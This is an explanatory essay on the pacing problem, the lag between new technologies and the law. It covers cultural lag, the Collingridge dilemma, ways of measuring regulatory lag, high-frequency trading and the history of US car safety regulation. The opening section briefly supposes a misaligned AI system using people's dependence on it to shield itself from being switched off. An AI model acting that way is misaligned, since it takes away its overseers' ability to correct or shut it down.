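# The pacing problem: how far technology regulation lags behind new technologies

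## What the pacing problem is, and whether law really lags

The pacing problem is the claim that technologies develop and spread faster than law and regulation can respond. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018) as a situation where "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". The regulatory lag is the time between a technology's use and the rules that respond to it.

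Those rules come in two forms. A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order that a court or agency can enforce. Soft law consists of standards, codes, guidelines and voluntary commitments that set expectations but that government cannot directly enforce. People who complain that law is too slow usually mean binding rules, and soft law comes up mainly as a proposed stopgap.

A slow response does more harm when people cannot easily give the technology up. AI dependence means relying on AI so heavily that withdrawing it would stop an important function, because people or older systems can no longer take over quickly. A bank would depend on AI in this sense if it let an AI system screen all its payments and then lost the staff and software that used to do the screening. The danger grows if the system is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such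 a system could use the dependence as protection, since switching it off would hurt the people deciding whether to do so. Binding rules could limit this dependence, but only if they took effect before it set in. Whether rules would arrive in time depends partly on whether law lags behind technology, and legal scholars disagree about that.

### From cultural lag to the pacing problem

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn named this kind of delay "cultural lag". He distinguished material culture, such as factories and machines, from the "adaptive culture" of customs, beliefs and laws through which people adjust to material conditions. He argued that material culture usually changes first and adaptive culture catches up later, sometimes after many years. He did not think this order was universal, since a society with enough foresight and planning could in principle adjust its rules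 before the material change or along with it.

Ogburn's main test was workmen's compensation, which pays injured workers without requiring them to sue and prove that the employer was at fault. He judged that machine industry had made accidents common enough to call for such a system by some point between 1850 and 1870. American states adopted it around 1915. No general state law was in force before 1910, and by January 1922 all but six of the 48 states had one. The lag was therefore about half a century, though its start is much less certain than its end because nobody had counted industrial accidents in the early years. Ogburn estimated that there were 3,500 deaths in 1870 by applying a 1913 death rate, about one per thousand workers a year, to the 3.5 million men in industrial jobs in 1870. He thought that even half as many deaths would have justified a law.

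Other countries with the same machines passed compensation acts sooner, Germany and Austria in the 1880s and Britain and France in the 1890s. So technology alone cannot explain the American delay, and Ogburn looked for causes in politics. Most state legislatures met only every two years. Workers felt the need for change, but it required action by the whole society, and such reforms often put costs on wealthier people who saw no benefit to themselves.

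David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described the problem differently in 1980. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012). By the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, would remain even if a legislature could pass laws overnight, because lawmakers would still not know about the harm early on.

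*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how technologies become harder to control over time. People and institutions adjust their behaviour around a technology, and groups with an interest in its survival form and obstruct control. Collingridge used the word "entrenchment" for the way other technologies come to rely on the first one, until changing it means changing them too. Dependence on AI would be an extreme case. Collingridge also proposed remedies, though Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. One remedy was to keep several technical options open, so that society never relies on a single technology. On this view, a system of many small units is easier to change than one made of a few very large units.

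Larry Downes, a writer on technology and business, summed up the difference in speed in a slogan. In 1998 he wrote that social, political and economic systems change incrementally while technology changes exponentially. His 2009 book *The Laws of Disruption* included legal systems as well. *Even Chinese Communists Understand the Fundamental Law of Disruption* (2011), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a policy blog to which Downes contributed, gives the book's wording as "Technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". In *Innovation and the Legal System*, Downes (2009) described collisions between innovation and the law as growing more frequent and more deadly.

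The evidence that technology changes "exponentially" comes mostly from prices. Technology Liberation Front (2018) cited a fall in the price of Internet data transit from about $1,200 per megabit per second in 1998 to $0.02 in 2017, and a fall in the cost of sequencing a human genome from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. But laws respond to how many people use a technology and whom it harms, and prices are only loosely related to either.

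Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, brought these strands together under the name "pacing problem". The volume, which grew out of a project at Arizona State University, argues that science and technology have sped up while legal institutions have slowed down: legislatures are often in gridlock, agencies struggle to issue rules, and courts can take years to decide a case. Marchant's half-serious example was a suit before the European Court of Human Rights to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that supposedly might destroy the Earth. The court refused to delay the start-up, and a spokesperson reportedly said that a decision on the merits could take several years.

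Administrative lawyers call the slowing of agencies "ossification". In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) recounts the standard explanation, law professor Thomas McGarity's. Rulemaking in the United States has accumulated cost-benefit analyses, environmental assessments and executive review. Agency lawyers expect a court challenge to almost any rule, so they cut or rewrite whatever a judge might dislike, and officials start to avoid making rules at all. This is the dominant view in the field, though scholars have disagreed about how well the data support it.

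According to Marchant, the lag leaves some technologies under old frameworks that no longer fit them and others without meaningful oversight. Andrew Askland, in his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, gives the example of privacy, where regulators write rules for information technology as it exists at the time and companies' practices soon fall outside the wording. Marchant also told ASU News that regulators have traditionally asked whether a product is safe and whether it works, a remit that leaves out privacy, autonomy and human enhancement. Regulating faster would not address those questions unless the remit also changed.

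### Four kinds of legal problem

All of this assumes that law and technology each have a speed. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) asked what people mean when they say that law has fallen behind. She found the same four complaints in fields as different as railways, computing and in vitro fertilisation (IVF).

A new technology may create a need for special rules. Railway networks in the 1800s physically endangered employees and local communities and concentrated economic power. Governments had to decide what to restrict and what to subsidise. In other cases, it is unclear how an existing rule applies. When a divorced couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial judge treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. An appeals court then gave the couple joint control, and the state supreme court decided that embryos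 were neither persons nor property.

A clear rule can also cover too much or too little, which lawyers call over-inclusiveness and under-inclusiveness. The Americans with Disabilities Act prohibited employers from discriminating over an existing disability. As the Supreme Court read it, the act probably gave no remedy to a healthy person whom an employer rejected because a genetic test showed a risk of future illness. The last complaint is that rules can become obsolete. A California law of 1872 presumed that a husband who lived with his wife was the father of her child unless he was impotent. This was a sensible way to avoid speculation when nobody could test paternity. Litigants began to use blood tests as evidence in the 1930s, but California did not change the rule until 1980.

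Rules can be uncertain or badly aimed without any new technology, but Bennett Moses argues that lawmakers can control ordinary drafting faults. Someone who bans vehicles from a park can decide in advance whether to include bicycles, but cannot decide about a machine that nobody has imagined. When such a machine appears, critics may fairly accuse lawmakers of reacting slowly, but they cannot say that the original rule was a mistake.

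The four problems also take different amounts of time to resolve. A court can settle an uncertainty as soon as somebody brings a case, and it cannot refuse to decide because the technology is new. Special rules usually have to wait for a legislature or an agency. A single figure for how far "the law" is behind would combine these different delays.

Bennett Moses therefore warns against picturing law and technology as runners in a race. The metaphor treats both as being at some measurable stage of progress, and she found almost no attempt in the literature to justify it. Most inventions need no legal response. The electric can opener needed none, and Bennett Moses (2003), in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, notes that the latest Holden, an Australian make of car, is subject to the same road rules as the previous model. She still accepts part of the old complaint, because technological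 change does create legal problems. But anyone who says that law lags has to name the conduct, the harm and the missing rule before the lag can be dated and measured.

### The law that already applies

The most direct objection to the pacing problem is that, as Bennett Moses notes, all conduct involving a new technology is subject to law from the first day. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly designed device. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, does not depend on the tool that caused the injury. Contract and criminal law also mostly apply regardless of the tool used.

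Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, has taken this argument furthest for AI. ChatGPT falsely told users that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Building on work by the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, Dickinson says defamation by a machine does not call for new legislation, because defamation law has never required a human author. It requires that the defendant published a false and damaging statement and was at fault. A developer is therefore liable if a defective design produced the statement, or if the developer learned of the falsehood, had a chance to correct it and went on publishing. Courts have dealt with mechanical errors before. A 1983 Georgia case concerned a telephone directory that printed a repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Self-driving cars also fit existing categories, since the manufacturer is liable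 for defects and the human driver for careless use.

Stretching old legal categories to cover new technologies can work well, but it can be slow. Friedman's *Does Technology Require New Law?* describes how American courts split over whether copyright protected computer programs. Some judges thought a program on a chip was a machine part, and they had a 1908 precedent in which the Supreme Court refused protection to player-piano rolls. Congress settled the matter in 1980 by amending the copyright statute. For the law of parenthood, Friedman preferred a small adjustment over a new code. He would keep the old rules for children conceived in the traditional way and, for all others, treat as parents the people who intended to take on that role.

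Dickinson concedes that AI strains the framework in one place. A self-driving car may swerve to avoid an obstacle that does not exist, and investigators may be unable to tell whether the cause was the code, the training data or an interaction between subsystems. Negligence law depends on finding someone at fault. When that is impossible, Dickinson thinks the courts still have options, including changing nothing and leaving the loss with the person who suffered it.

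Ogburn's own example shows that option in practice. The general law of negligence covered factory and railway accidents throughout the nineteenth century, but employers acquired three defences under it. A worker could not recover for the ordinary risks of the job, for an accident to which his own carelessness had contributed, or for one that a fellow employee had caused. State legislators later softened these defences in places, but the law still reached few of the injured. Of 902 accidents that New York's Labor Department investigated, 44 per cent brought the worker no compensation.

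The same rules weakened the incentive to prevent accidents. General law had applied to the railways from the start, but it left much of the cost of an accident with the workers, even though the railways were best placed to improve safety. Bennett Moses gives figures for the American railways in 1890, when air brakes and automatic couplers were already available. Of 94,787 new freight cars that year, only 16,287 had train brakes and about a third had automatic couplers. In 1893 Congress passed a special statute that required the equipment and removed the assumption-of-risk defence from employers who did without it.

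### Whether law only follows

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, objects to the premise of the pacing problem. The description of the University of Oxford's *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* sets out the widely accepted picture she disputes, in which facts and artefacts come first and norms afterwards, so law is "a follower, not a leader". According to Jasanoff's *Law, Science, and Technology*, this picture overlooks how law shapes what counts as evidence and proof, what counts as an invention and who owns it, and how much risk is acceptable. It also overlooks the demand that legal proceedings create for new kinds of expertise. In *Making Order*, Jasanoff (2007) argued that science and law are so entangled that close study of a patent suit or an evidence hearing can reveal as much about how scientific knowledge is produced as study of a laboratory.

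Others take similar positions. A commentary published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) draws on law and political economy, an approach that studies how law builds markets and distributes power. It accepts that law may come "too early or too late" but objects to treating timing as the whole problem, because law is already present while people are producing the technology. Fairfield, in a book from Cambridge University Press, calls law a social technology for regulating behaviour and argues that it can keep up if the work of overhauling it begins now.

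Jasanoff's account describes more accurately how technologies come about, and industrial accidents again support it. English and American judges laid down the employers' defences in cases between 1837 and 1842, early in the railway age. They responded quickly to the new machines, but in favour of the owners, and protection for the people who worked on the machines came late. Her critique therefore refutes the idea that law as a whole lags behind technology. It still allows for a lag in one particular protection, and gives a reason to expect one, because the rules that help a technology spread may arrive well before the rules that restrain it.

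### The case for doing less

Dickinson argues more broadly that hasty special rules for new technologies do more harm than late ones. He sees a recurring cycle, from the printing press to comic books to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a technology, then fear it, then legislate. In his elevator example, courts had handled early accidents with the ordinary duty of reasonable care, and legislators added detailed rules on top of it. Many states made it illegal for anyone under eighteen to operate an elevator that moved faster than 200 feet per minute, a little over two miles per hour. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

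The comedy also contains a serious account of why such laws go wrong. Legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, because the relevant knowledge is scattered among many people and much of it does not exist yet. Large companies have the most at stake in the details and the best means of shaping them, so rules meant to restrain them can end up protecting them from competitors. Vague prohibitions let officials enforce them selectively. People may also come to use the technology in ways that turn a narrow law into a sweeping one. For example, Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in the 1980s to deal with hacking, but by 2021 the Supreme Court was considering whether a policeman had committed a federal crime by searching a licence-plate database for personal reasons. The Court ruled six to three that he had not, and noted that the government's reading would also have made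 it a crime to embellish an online dating profile.

Dickinson accepts that rulemaking is slow and makes this part of his case. If a rule takes years to write and years more to amend, it will be out of date by the time it applies. Broad standards such as reasonableness and good faith last longer because a judge decides what they require later, knowing the facts. Bennett Moses gives an example that supports him. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 was supposed to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, but Congress wrote it around digital tapes, and it did nothing about the far greater volume of copying that moved to the Internet.

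His evidence is selective, though. Novels and comic books are easy cases, since the feared harm was mostly imaginary. Industrial machinery was killing thousands of people a year, and the special statutes on it improved on the common law. Laws can also become too general to be useful, as Bennett Moses shows with a hypothetical law on car brakes. If the law requires anti-lock brakes, it excludes other brakes that perform as well. If it sets a stopping distance instead, it treats all existing brakes fairly but would unfairly exclude a future car that stops slowly and bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Each step towards generality removes an unfairness of this kind, but the last step is a duty to act so as to preserve human life, which no engineer could use to design a car.

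Relying on courts has limits too. Bennett Moses considers judge-made law remarkably flexible and in some circumstances better than legislation, but also slow and piecemeal. Judges decide the disputes that litigants bring them. They usually act after the damage is done, awarding compensation case by case, which works better for an individual claim, such as a defamed mayor's, than for a danger spread across a whole industry. Dickinson accepts some legal change in response to technology, but thinks it should be rare, modest and general.

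His argument is strong against a statute that singles out a new tool for a wrong that tort, contract or criminal law already covers. The lack of a special rule then does no harm, however long it lasts. A lag matters when general law leaves a specific harm uncontrolled, and dependence on AI looks like such a harm. A company that hands a critical function to an AI system and gives up its old capacity to perform it has usually injured nobody and broken no contract, so a court has nothing to decide until the function stops.

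## How regulatory lag is measured

The length of a regulatory lag depends on which two events a writer chooses as its start and end. Ogburn measured a lag of half a century for workmen's compensation, counting from when accidents had become common enough to justify a law. If he had counted from the first steam-powered factories to 1948, when Mississippi became the last state to adopt such a law, the lag would have been well over a century.

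### Six dates

People usually start or stop the clock at one of six points:

1. First practical use, when somebody outside a laboratory relies on the technology to do a job.
2. Wide use, when about a quarter of the relevant people, households or firms use it, or the nearest date the data allow.
3. The first widely recognised serious harm.
4. The first binding rule aimed at the technology, as opposed to a general law that happens to cover it.
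5. Application of a comprehensive regime, meaning the day on which companies must start to obey rules that cover the technology's main risks.
6. The first evidence that the regime works.

The events can happen in a different order, since legislators sometimes act before a technology has hurt anyone. The threshold of a quarter is arbitrary, but a fixed threshold stops a writer from picking whichever date makes the lag look longest.

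The fifth date is the day a law starts to apply, which can be years after its adoption. During this transition period, nobody has to obey the law yet. Enforcement may come later still. Americans were using tone-generating devices to make free telephone calls by the late 1960s, and Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986. The first large federal crackdown on hackers, Operation Sundevil, came in 1990.

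The sixth date is the hardest to find. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the main indexes of AI governance count laws and strategies but do not track whether they reduce harm. It recommends the approach of the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, who separates what regulators do, how companies respond and whether the original problem shrinks. Only the last is good evidence that regulation works.

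### Lag and delay

Regulatory delay, the opposite of regulatory lag, occurs when a technology is ready but nobody may use it until an official gives permission, as with a new drug awaiting approval. Most software can be sold without permission, so it is subject to lag.

Economists often use "regulatory lag" differently, to mean the time a regulated company waits before it can change its prices. Ippolito's 1979 study of car insurance, for example, found that the period of price changes was 11 months in American states without price regulation and 21 months in states with it. The ten-month difference is closer to delay in this report's sense. This kind of research mostly covers insurers, utilities and other industries that already have a regulator. There is much less data on how long new technologies go without rules, and most estimates come from individual case histories.

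Some laws are hard to classify. Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars in 2011, an apparent lag of six years after several such cars completed a desert course in a US government competition. Google had asked for the law, which required the state's motor vehicle department to write rules for testing and licensing the cars. By then, Google's cars had driven more than 100,000 miles on public roads in states that neither allowed nor prohibited them. The law mainly gave the industry legal certainty and left open who would pay after a crash, so a researcher interested in accident victims would have to count the lag as continuing after 2011.

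### High-frequency trading

In high-frequency trading, computers buy and sell securities in fractions of a second, often to profit from tiny differences in price. It became feasible in the United States around 1998, stayed marginal for some years and grew rapidly from 2005. Only a few hundred firms did it, so adoption measured by the number of firms would never reach a quarter of the market. But measured by trades, the data company Tabb Group estimated that high-speed firms accounted for 61 per cent of American share trading in 2009.

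On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The temporary loss was a trillion dollars, according to Oxford Law Blogs (2020). The exchanges already had circuit breakers, which halt all trading when the market falls too far, but the lowest threshold was a 10 per cent drop in the Dow Jones index. The index fell by at most 9.16 per cent, so the circuit breakers were not triggered. Five weeks later, on 10 June, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, introduced circuit breakers for single stocks. If a share price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, exchanges had to stop trading in that share for five minutes.

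The European Union took longer to regulate algorithmic trading and went further. The European Commission proposed a revised law on financial markets, known as MiFID II, in October 2011. The EU adopted the law in May 2014, and it applied from 3 January 2018. It requires firms that trade by algorithm to test their systems and to be able to cancel all their orders at once.

| Start of the lag | To US single-stock circuit breakers (June 2010) | To application of MiFID II (January 2018) |
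|---|---|---|
| Trading becomes feasible (about 1998) | about 12 years | about 20 years |
| Rapid growth begins (2005) | about 5 years | about 13 years |
| Flash crash (6 May 2010) | 5 weeks | 7 years 8 months |

All six figures are correct, but each measures something different. The five weeks show how fast a regulator can act after a shock when it already has the legal power and a familiar tool. The SEC also had a head start, because it had asked for public comments on high-frequency trading in January 2010. The new rule was narrow, beginning as a six-month trial for S&P 500 stocks. It paused trading by everyone, human or machine, so on a strict reading it was not aimed at high-frequency trading.

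The figure of nearly eight years has a different weakness, because it runs from an American crash to a European law. The EU took about two and a half years to turn the proposal into law, and the transition period then lasted more than three and a half years, almost half of the total. As for the sixth date, flash crashes are so rare that a few years without one would be little evidence of whether either set of rules worked.

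### How long agencies take to write rules

The best data on regulatory lag cover only rulemaking time, which is how long an agency takes from starting work on a rule to issuing it. They leave out the years before the agency starts, including any that Congress spends deciding whether to give it the power to act, and the transition period after the rule is issued.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has measured regulatory lag twice. *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) covered 16 randomly selected significant rules issued between January 2006 and May 2008, two from each of eight offices. The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. SEC rules averaged just over a year, transport rules just over three, environmental rules five and a half, and food and drug rules seven. Each of these averages is based on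 only four rules, so one slow case makes a large difference, such as a rule on prescription drug labelling that took 13 years. GAO warned that the sample did not represent all agencies or all rules.

The start dates are also uncertain. Agencies gave GAO their best estimates, and officials said staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official start. The date a proposed rule was published is much easier to establish, but for most of the 16 rules, agencies had done at least half of the work by then.

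GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) used a more clearly defined starting point. It covered all 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. It timed each one from OSHA's first announcement in the government's official journal that it was working on the standard or, if there was none, from the standard's first appearance on OSHA's published agenda. The standards took an average of seven years and nine months, with a range of 15 months to about 19 years. The nine standards with deadlines set by Congress or a court took about half as long as the rest. But Congress had also excused at least three of those nine from some of the usual procedure, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference.

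Averages that count only finished rules can understate delay, as GAO's figures for OSHA show. Standards took an average of 70 months in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. But the 2000s average covers only ten standards, compared with 23 in the 1990s, and leaves out some of the slowest, which were still unfinished when GAO did its count. OSHA had been working on standards for silica dust since 1997, beryllium since 2000 and walking surfaces since 2003. It completed all three between March 2016 and January 2017, after roughly 13 to 19 years, far longer than the 2000s average of about seven and a half years.

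A final rule does not always end the lag either. OSHA issued a rule on ergonomics, and Congress then struck it down. Weissman (2016), the president of the consumer group Public Citizen, described a longer example, mercury from power stations, in testimony to a House committee. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the first step towards regulation in 2000 and issued rules in 2005, but a court threw them out in 2008. The agency issued new rules in 2011. The Supreme Court found fault with those in 2015, by which time most utilities had complied or were on their way to complying. The rulemaking took five years if measured to the first rules, or eleven if measured to the rules that changed what power stations did.

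### A larger count

Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, used a much larger set of rules, taken from the Unified Agenda, a list of planned rules that the federal government publishes twice a year. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016) gives an average of 2.4 years for economically significant rules, which are mostly those with an effect of at least $100 million a year. The average was 4.4 years when the agency first published an advance notice saying it was considering a rule and asking for comments.

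Advance notices do not necessarily add two years. The tables in Weissman's testimony show that only 51 of the 736 economically significant rules had one, and agencies may use them mainly for difficult subjects. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* makes this point, and adds that there is no hard evidence on how much of the total delay comes from technical difficulty, procedure or politics. Its rough check of five years of data found that formal White House review took about 6 per cent of the time for economically significant rules.

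Public Citizen and GAO reach quite different figures for the same agencies. For the EPA, Public Citizen reports 3.8 years and GAO five and a half. For OSHA, Public Citizen's figure is the higher one, at 12.5 years compared with less than eight from GAO. These Public Citizen figures cover only economically significant rules and are measured from when a rule first appears on the agenda. Agencies have some control over that date, and a rule they list late will seem to have taken less time. Nou and Stiglitz, in *Strategic Rulemaking Disclosure*, describe complaints that agencies deliberately leave rules off the agenda to avoid political opposition.

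The choice of start date can also be political. When Public Citizen published a related study of rules issued at the end of a presidency, the American Action Forum, a think tank critical of regulation, accused it of "creating arbitrary timelines". The think tank preferred to count from the proposed rule, by which measure an efficiency standard for clothes washers had taken only 97 days.

Public Citizen also reported that rulemaking was getting slower. Economically significant rules took an average of 2.0 years in 2013, 3.4 in 2015 and 3.8 in the first part of 2016. Some of this increase probably comes from the method. The main table covers only rules begun and finished between 1996 and 2016, so a rule finished in 2001 could have taken five or six years at most, while one finished in 2016 could have taken twenty. The silica standard, which took more than 19 years, could only have appeared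 at the end of the period. But this effect should fade as the records get longer, and it does not easily explain such a large rise between 2013 and 2016.

### Laws in Europe, and the first counts for AI

The 415 EU laws completed in the 2019–2024 term took an average of 20 months from the Commission's proposal to signature, according to the European Parliament's *Developments and trends in the ordinary legislative procedure*. Excluding urgent measures, many of them for Brexit and the pandemic, the average was 24 months. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found little change from the previous term. Laws agreed at first reading, the earliest stage, took 17 months on average, compared with 18 in the previous term. Those that went to a second reading took an average of 39 months in both terms.

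The EU and American figures measure different stages of regulation, so they can't show that Europe is faster. The EU figures measure how long a legislature took to pass laws, while GAO and Public Citizen measured how long agencies took to act under powers a legislature had already given them. The EU figures also count time only from when the Commission has finished its proposal. Like the American figures, they leave out some cases. The Commission withdrew 43 proposals during the term, and a law on the coordination of social security, proposed in 2016, was still unfinished when the term ended.

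*Exploring Known Unknowns* applies the same kind of count to AI, starting from the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It gives about 120 days for Italy's response, 334 for an American executive order and 373 for the EU's AI Act. The last figure depends heavily on the end date, which was 8 December 2023, when negotiators reached a political agreement. The act did not become law until 2024, and its duties began to apply in stages after that. The start date is just as much of a problem, because the Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Italy was quick because its regulator used a data protection law already in force.

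### Seeing, responding and helping

A long lag can have different causes, which a single number does not show. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) splits the lag into three parts. The paper is about AI-powered robots, but the division is useful for other technologies too.

Observational lag is the time before officials can reliably see where a technology is used and what it does. Liu's example is a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. The work has changed, but employment statistics don't reflect this because everyone still has a job. Ogburn had the same difficulty with the nineteenth century, when nobody counted industrial accidents, and the SEC had it after the flash crash. More than two years later, the SEC was still building a system to analyse trading data, and the system left out the third of trading that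 took place off the exchanges.

Institutional lag is the time from when officials have verified a problem to their first substantive response. Liu counts as substantive a new enforceable duty, a formal regulatory or competition review, or a funded programme of support, but not speeches or preliminary consultations. Distributive lag is the time from a measurable effect on wages, hours or regional employment until help reaches the people affected.

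Liu counts a formal review as a response, even if it never leads to a binding requirement. Liu also measures institutional lag from a verified signal, so the lag may look short or never begin for a government that collects no data and therefore rarely verifies anything. Liu partly addresses this problem by asking what share of uses the official data cover, since a regulator that responds within a month may be seeing only a tenth of cases.

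### Which cases get counted

Writers on the pacing problem tend to choose famous failures, because a law that arrived quickly and worked makes a less interesting example. Liu acknowledges choosing the paper's historical cases, late Tsarist Russia and Weimar Germany, as clear examples that do not show what usually happens. Averaging such cases would overstate the typical lag.

Other omissions make the lag look shorter than it is. A technology without a rule has no end date, so averages leave it out. Some of these technologies never needed a rule, such as the electric can opener in Bennett Moses's example, but for those that do, the lag is still growing.

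Abandoned rules disappear in the same way. After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, the federal mine safety agency began work on a rule about the hazards that had caused it. By 2017 the rule was on a list of withdrawn rulemakings (Common Dreams, 2017). Rules ordered by Congress can also go unfinished. In a later review, GAO found that the American vehicle safety agency had not completed most of the rules Congress had told it to write.

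This bias can be large. Suppose an agency starts five rules, finishes three of them after two, three and four years, and is still working on the other two after ten. The finished rules took three years on average, but the average for all five will be at least 5.8 years. In Public Citizen's data, the 18,146 completed rulemakings took 1.7 years on average, while the 6,165 uncompleted ones averaged 3.2 years.

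Researchers could measure regulatory lag by estimating what share of hazards had a binding rule five, ten or twenty years after people first recognised them. Medical researchers use a similar method when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They keep those patients in the analysis and estimate what share of the whole group survives to each point in time. Likewise, the list of hazards would have to include the ones that never led to a rule, which are the hardest to find in the records.

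## Cars: early traffic rules and late safety standards

The first British rules to cover cars were written before cars existed. In the 1860s Parliament passed Locomotive Acts for the heavy steam engines that hauled loads along public roads. The act of 1865 limited them to four miles an hour, or two in towns. It also required a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The historian Osborne notes that the limits later applied to all automobiles.

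*When was the first U.S. driver's license issued?* (Nix, 2016) dates the first modern car to Karl Benz's 1886 patent, 21 years after the act. The old rule was now over-inclusive in Bennett Moses's sense, because it applied the same restrictions to a light petrol car as to a steam tractor. French and German engineers kept improving these cars, and British enthusiasts and investors pressed Parliament to allow them on the roads. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons from the old restrictions. According to Mental Floss' *Ridiculous U.K. Traffic Laws of Yore*, the new speed limit was 14 miles an hour, and motorists celebrated by tearing a red flag in half and driving from London to Brighton. For these motorists, the ten years between Benz's patent and the exemption were closer to regulatory delay than to regulatory lag.

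### Licences and number plates

Rules for drivers soon followed. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 raised the speed limit again and introduced vehicle registration and driving licences from January 1904. In the United States, the individual states set these rules. Connecticut set a speed limit for cars in 1901, and Massachusetts and Missouri began to require driving licences in 1903. That year Massachusetts also became the first state to issue number plates, according to The Henry Ford's *Massachusetts Automobile Register License Plate, 1903*. The country then had about 80 million people and only 32,920 registered motor vehicles, as the Federal Highway Administration's *State Motor Vehicle Registrations, by Years, 1900* (1997) shows.

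States could act this early because they already controlled the roads, and because most voters did not own a car. Fast cars endangered people on foot and in horse-drawn vehicles. Car manufacturers and the American Automobile Association also wanted rules, provided they were uniform, and lobbied Congress for a national motoring law. Congress left the subject to the states, and the campaign faded by about 1910 as state laws became more alike.

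Massachusetts and Missouri at first issued licences without testing applicants. Rhode Island became the first state to require an examination, in 1908. A federal table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), shows that Missouri issued licences for 49 years before it introduced a test, and that Louisiana had no licence law until 1946. The Federal Highway Administration says that licences became mandatory in every state only in 1954, and examinations only in 1959.

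### Why the car's design escaped regulation

By 1920 there were about eight million cars for 24 million American households. Road deaths rose as well, to about 18,000 in 1924 and 40,000 by 1937. Streetsblog's *How America's Staggering Traffic Death Rate Became Matter of Fact* (2015), which covers research by Itai Vardi of Boston University, describes a "moral panic" over road deaths in the early years of the car. Norton's *Four Paradigms* (2015) argues that Americans of the 1920s were not unusually tolerant of the casualties. They responded with remedies that later generations would not have chosen. In December 1924, Commerce Secretary Herbert Hoover convened a national conference on street and highway safety.

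For the next forty years, most remedies focused on roads and the people who used them. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) is a history of airbag regulation by a former insurance executive whose company had campaigned for airbags. It describes a network of police officers, driving teachers and safety associations that called for better roads, stricter enforcement and more careful driving. These groups assumed that drivers caused almost every accident and that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. In 1936, a conference appointed by President Roosevelt argued instead that engineering could protect drivers from their own mistakes better than law enforcement could. It asked manufacturers to change their cars voluntarily, but they ignored the request.

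To show that design mattered, researchers needed to know what injured people in a crash, but nobody collected that information systematically. Hugh DeHaven, who had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know why, led a research project on crash injuries at Cornell's medical school. The project helped the Indiana State Police design a way of recording accidents. A 1952 report found that in most fatal rural crashes, people were thrown out of the car. Most of those who died inside the car had hit the doors, the steering assembly or the windscreen.

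William Haddon, a public health doctor, and his colleague James Goddard later called this impact the "second collision". Even if the driver caused the first collision, such as between the car and a tree, the car's design largely determined what happened in the second. In Liu's terms, this was an observational lag of about three decades from the alarm of the 1920s.

Manufacturers responded to some of the research. They began to fit safer door latches after a Cornell report in 1954, and Ford built its 1956 advertising around safety. Chevrolet outsold Ford by a wide margin early in that model year, and many in the industry concluded, on weak evidence, that "safety does not sell". Buyers had ordered far more seat belts than Ford expected, and some of its executives thought sales would have been lower without the campaign.

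No federal agency had general power over car design, and Congress was slow to create one. The American Medical Association called for a national regulator in 1955. Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman, held hearings on traffic safety the next year, but the first law to come out of his efforts covered only cars bought by the federal government. The House passed it in three successive sessions before the Senate agreed to consider it, in return for Roberts's help with a bill on medical care for fishermen. President Johnson signed it in August 1964.

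### What changed in 1965 and 1966

The pressure for action on car safety came from a small group of doctors, officials and politicians who had learned from the research on the second collision. Albaum finds no evidence that a broad consumer movement was demanding it. Annual road deaths had risen from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966, and 79 per cent of families owned a car by 1965, but deaths had been high for decades.

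Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on traffic safety in March 1965. In July, Senator Robert Kennedy asked the heads of General Motors on national television how much the company had spent on safety research the year before. They first answered $1.2 million, in a year when the company made $1.7 billion in profit. General Motors later put the research figure at $193 million. Late that year, Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had helped prepare the hearings, published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, an attack on car design. Reporters then discovered that General Motors had hired private detectives to investigate him, and the company's president apologised to him before Ribicoff's subcommittee.

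The scandal weakened the industry just as Congress was considering a bill. Johnson had proposed in March 1966 that the government wait two years and set standards only if existing ones proved inadequate, but Congress removed the wait. Manufacturers had a reason to accept federal standards, since separate state rules would have made mass production harder. The House passed its bill 371 to 0, according to the University of Delaware, and Johnson signed the final version on 9 September 1966.

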